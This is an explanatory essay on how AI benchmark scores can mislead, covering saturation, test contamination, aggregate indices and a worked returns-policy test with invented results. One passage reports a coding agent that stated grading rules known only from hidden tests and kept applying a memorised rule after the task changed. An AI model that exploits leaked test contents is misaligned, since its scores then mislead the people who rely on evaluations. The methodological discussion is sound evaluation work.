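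Benchmark developers often don't show that a score measures what it is meant to measure, or that a difference between scores is more than chance. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These shares are approximate, because reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately.

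### Saturated and leaked tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer separate them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that nearly half of 60 language benchmarks were saturated. They compared the first and fifth best scores, *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub>, with the standard error of the difference:

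saturation = exp(−*R*<sup>2</sup>), where *R* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>) ÷ standard error.

The result is close to 1 when the scores are too close to tell apart. The researchers calculated the standard error as if a test with *n* questions had only √*n*, to stop very large tests from dominating the analysis. With 900 questions and scores of 93% and 90%, their method gives 0.84, which they class as high saturation, while the usual standard error gives 0.005, or very low saturation. The two methods rank the benchmarks similarly, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stay in the same class, so "nearly half" depends heavily on the choice of standard error.

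Saturation has affected some of the best-known tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models have scored above 90% on MMLU and that developers reported no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. A one-point lead near the ceiling is poor evidence of any difference in ability, let alone in how models handle context that contradicts what they have learned.

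Contamination (test items getting into the training data) also weakens the inference. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models without assistant training) on 20 benchmarks. The researchers let each model continue writing after its answer and checked whether it reproduced other test items word for word. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, the model's average score fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first place to last.

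Marking every leaked item wrong is very harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. If each of the four models could have solved about two-thirds of its leaked items unaided, ERNIE would still rank first. The leak makes ERNIE's score unreliable, but it doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

Contamination can also make a changed task harder, as familiarity did with the famous puzzles. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites Schaeffer and Räuker's study of Kimi K3.1 as a coding agent. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated grading rules that appeared only in the benchmark's hidden tests. When the researchers edited a task file to contradict such a rule, the model kept applying the old one. This second-hand account doesn't include how often that happened, but the memorised rule probably helped the model on the original test and misled it after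 the change.

### What aggregates are good for

Abilities on different benchmarks are strongly correlated across a wide range of models, so someone with no other information should choose a high scorer over a much lower one. Fodor (2025) concludes in *Line Goes Up?* that benchmark scores are not a reliable indicator of a language model's general abilities. He is right that a score matters only if there is reason to think it predicts performance on related real tasks, but his conclusion goes too far if it means ignoring the scores.

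Aggregate scores also save readers from running the tests themselves, and they are fairly stable. Kearns points out that combining many imperfect measurements should improve the estimate of an ability, because independent errors tend to average out. But if none of the tests includes context that contradicts what a model has learned, adding more tests of the same kind won't fill that gap.

Contamination may also distort rankings less than scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 models' results on original and paraphrased questions. Contamination mostly raised scores by similar amounts and seldom changed the order. That is reassuring for ordinary questions, but the paraphrases keep the original answers, so they don't test whether a model can give a different answer when the context contradicts the one it learned.

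The 0.8-point gap in the opening example accurately measures how much the choice of model matters to a user if 2% of their requests involve conflict and mistakes on those requests matter no more than other mistakes. The average becomes misleading when the user's mix of requests differs from the benchmark's. If 30% of requests involved conflict, the same two models would score 88.4% and 76.4%.

The aggregate score also misleads when mistakes under conflict do more harm than ordinary ones. In 1,000 requests, with the original 2% involving conflict, both models make about 78 ordinary mistakes, but one makes 4 mistakes under conflict and the other makes 12. If each conflict mistake does as much harm as ten ordinary ones, the two models do the harm of about 118 and 198 ordinary mistakes.

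### What to report beside the total

Anyone who needs to know how a model handles context that contradicts what it has learned can publish a small separate test beside the aggregate score. The test's description should start with which behaviour counts as correct, because this depends on the task.

Each conflict item needs a matched default version, so that a lower score doesn't just reflect harder questions. Ideally, it also has a fictitious version, to separate the effect of conflict from the effect of novelty.

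A report of the gap should also give both accuracies, because a user choosing a model usually cares most about how often it is right in the altered condition. The gap is more useful for working out what went wrong.

Evaluators should also split the results by kind of conflict. A single conflict score is another average, so good results on changed facts can hide bad results on redefined words, just as results on ordinary questions hide results on conflict items in a broad index.

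Asking more questions, and running each one several times, makes a single model's score more precise. But a claim that an index predicts how models handle conflicting context is about models in general, so its uncertainty also depends on how many models were tested, and thousands of questions can't make up for testing only six.

Some test items should come from the work the model will do. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, while 27.0% relied at least partly on conveniently available data. Items that name the wrong capital for a country are easy to produce but are a poor substitute for the documents an assistant will receive.

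### An assistant with a revised returns policy

Suppose a shop has long accepted returns within 30 days and now allows only 21. It also now accepts returns of sale items, which it used to refuse, and counts Saturday as a working day when it promises refunds. An AI assistant receives the revised policy with every customer's question. The old rules are common in retail and have been on the shop's website for years, so the model may well have learned them. The shop can check by asking the model about its rules without giving it the policy.

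The shop first decides that the assistant must follow the revised policy for new orders and the old one for orders placed before the change. The shop must also decide what the assistant should do if the policy seems to contain a mistake, such as a 210-day return period.

The shop then writes 200 questions based on real customer messages and asks each one twice, once with the old policy and once with the revised one. A customer who bought a kettle 24 days ago can return it under the old policy but not under the new one. A model that always refused would do well if every change made the shop stricter, so the test also needs the questions about sale items, where the answer changes from no to yes. The shop also includes a separate set of questions whose answers don't change, to check that the revision hasn't disrupted anything else.

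The table gives invented results for two models on the 200 questions whose answers change. Model A has the higher score on a broad index.

| Change | Questions | Model A: old policy (%) | Model A: revised policy (%) | Model B: old policy (%) | Model B: revised policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days, not 30 | 80 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 90.0 |
| Sale items accepted | 60 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 85.0 |
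| Saturday counts as a working day | 60 | 95.0 | 60.0 | 90.0 | 85.0 |
| All | 200 | 96.0 | 83.0 | 91.0 | 87.0 |

Model A's gap is 13 points and Model B's is 4. The uncertainty of a matched gap depends on the questions that a model gets right with only one of the two policies. If *b* is the number it gets right only with the old policy, *c* the number it gets right only with the revised one and *n* the number of pairs, then

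gap = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)<sup>2</sup> ÷ *n*] ÷ *n*.

If *b* is 30 and *c* is 4 for Model A, its gap is 13 points, give or take 5.4. For Model B, values of 14 and 6 give a gap of 4 points, give or take 4.3, so Model B may have no real gap.

Overall, Model B is 4 points more accurate with the revised policy, but the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, so the shop shouldn't choose Model B on the total alone. Model B's 25-point lead on the working-day questions is a better reason to choose it, because the margin of error there is about 15 points.

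In one of these questions, the shop approves a refund on a Thursday and promises it within three working days. The deadline used to be Tuesday and is now Monday, but Model A often still answers Tuesday. To find out why, the shop can replace "working day" with an invented term, such as "dispatch day", defined as any day from Monday to Saturday. If Model A then answers correctly, the usual meaning of "working day" was probably causing the errors, and the shop can keep the model and reword its policy. If Model A still gets the deadline wrong, it probably has trouble counting the days, and a new term won't help.
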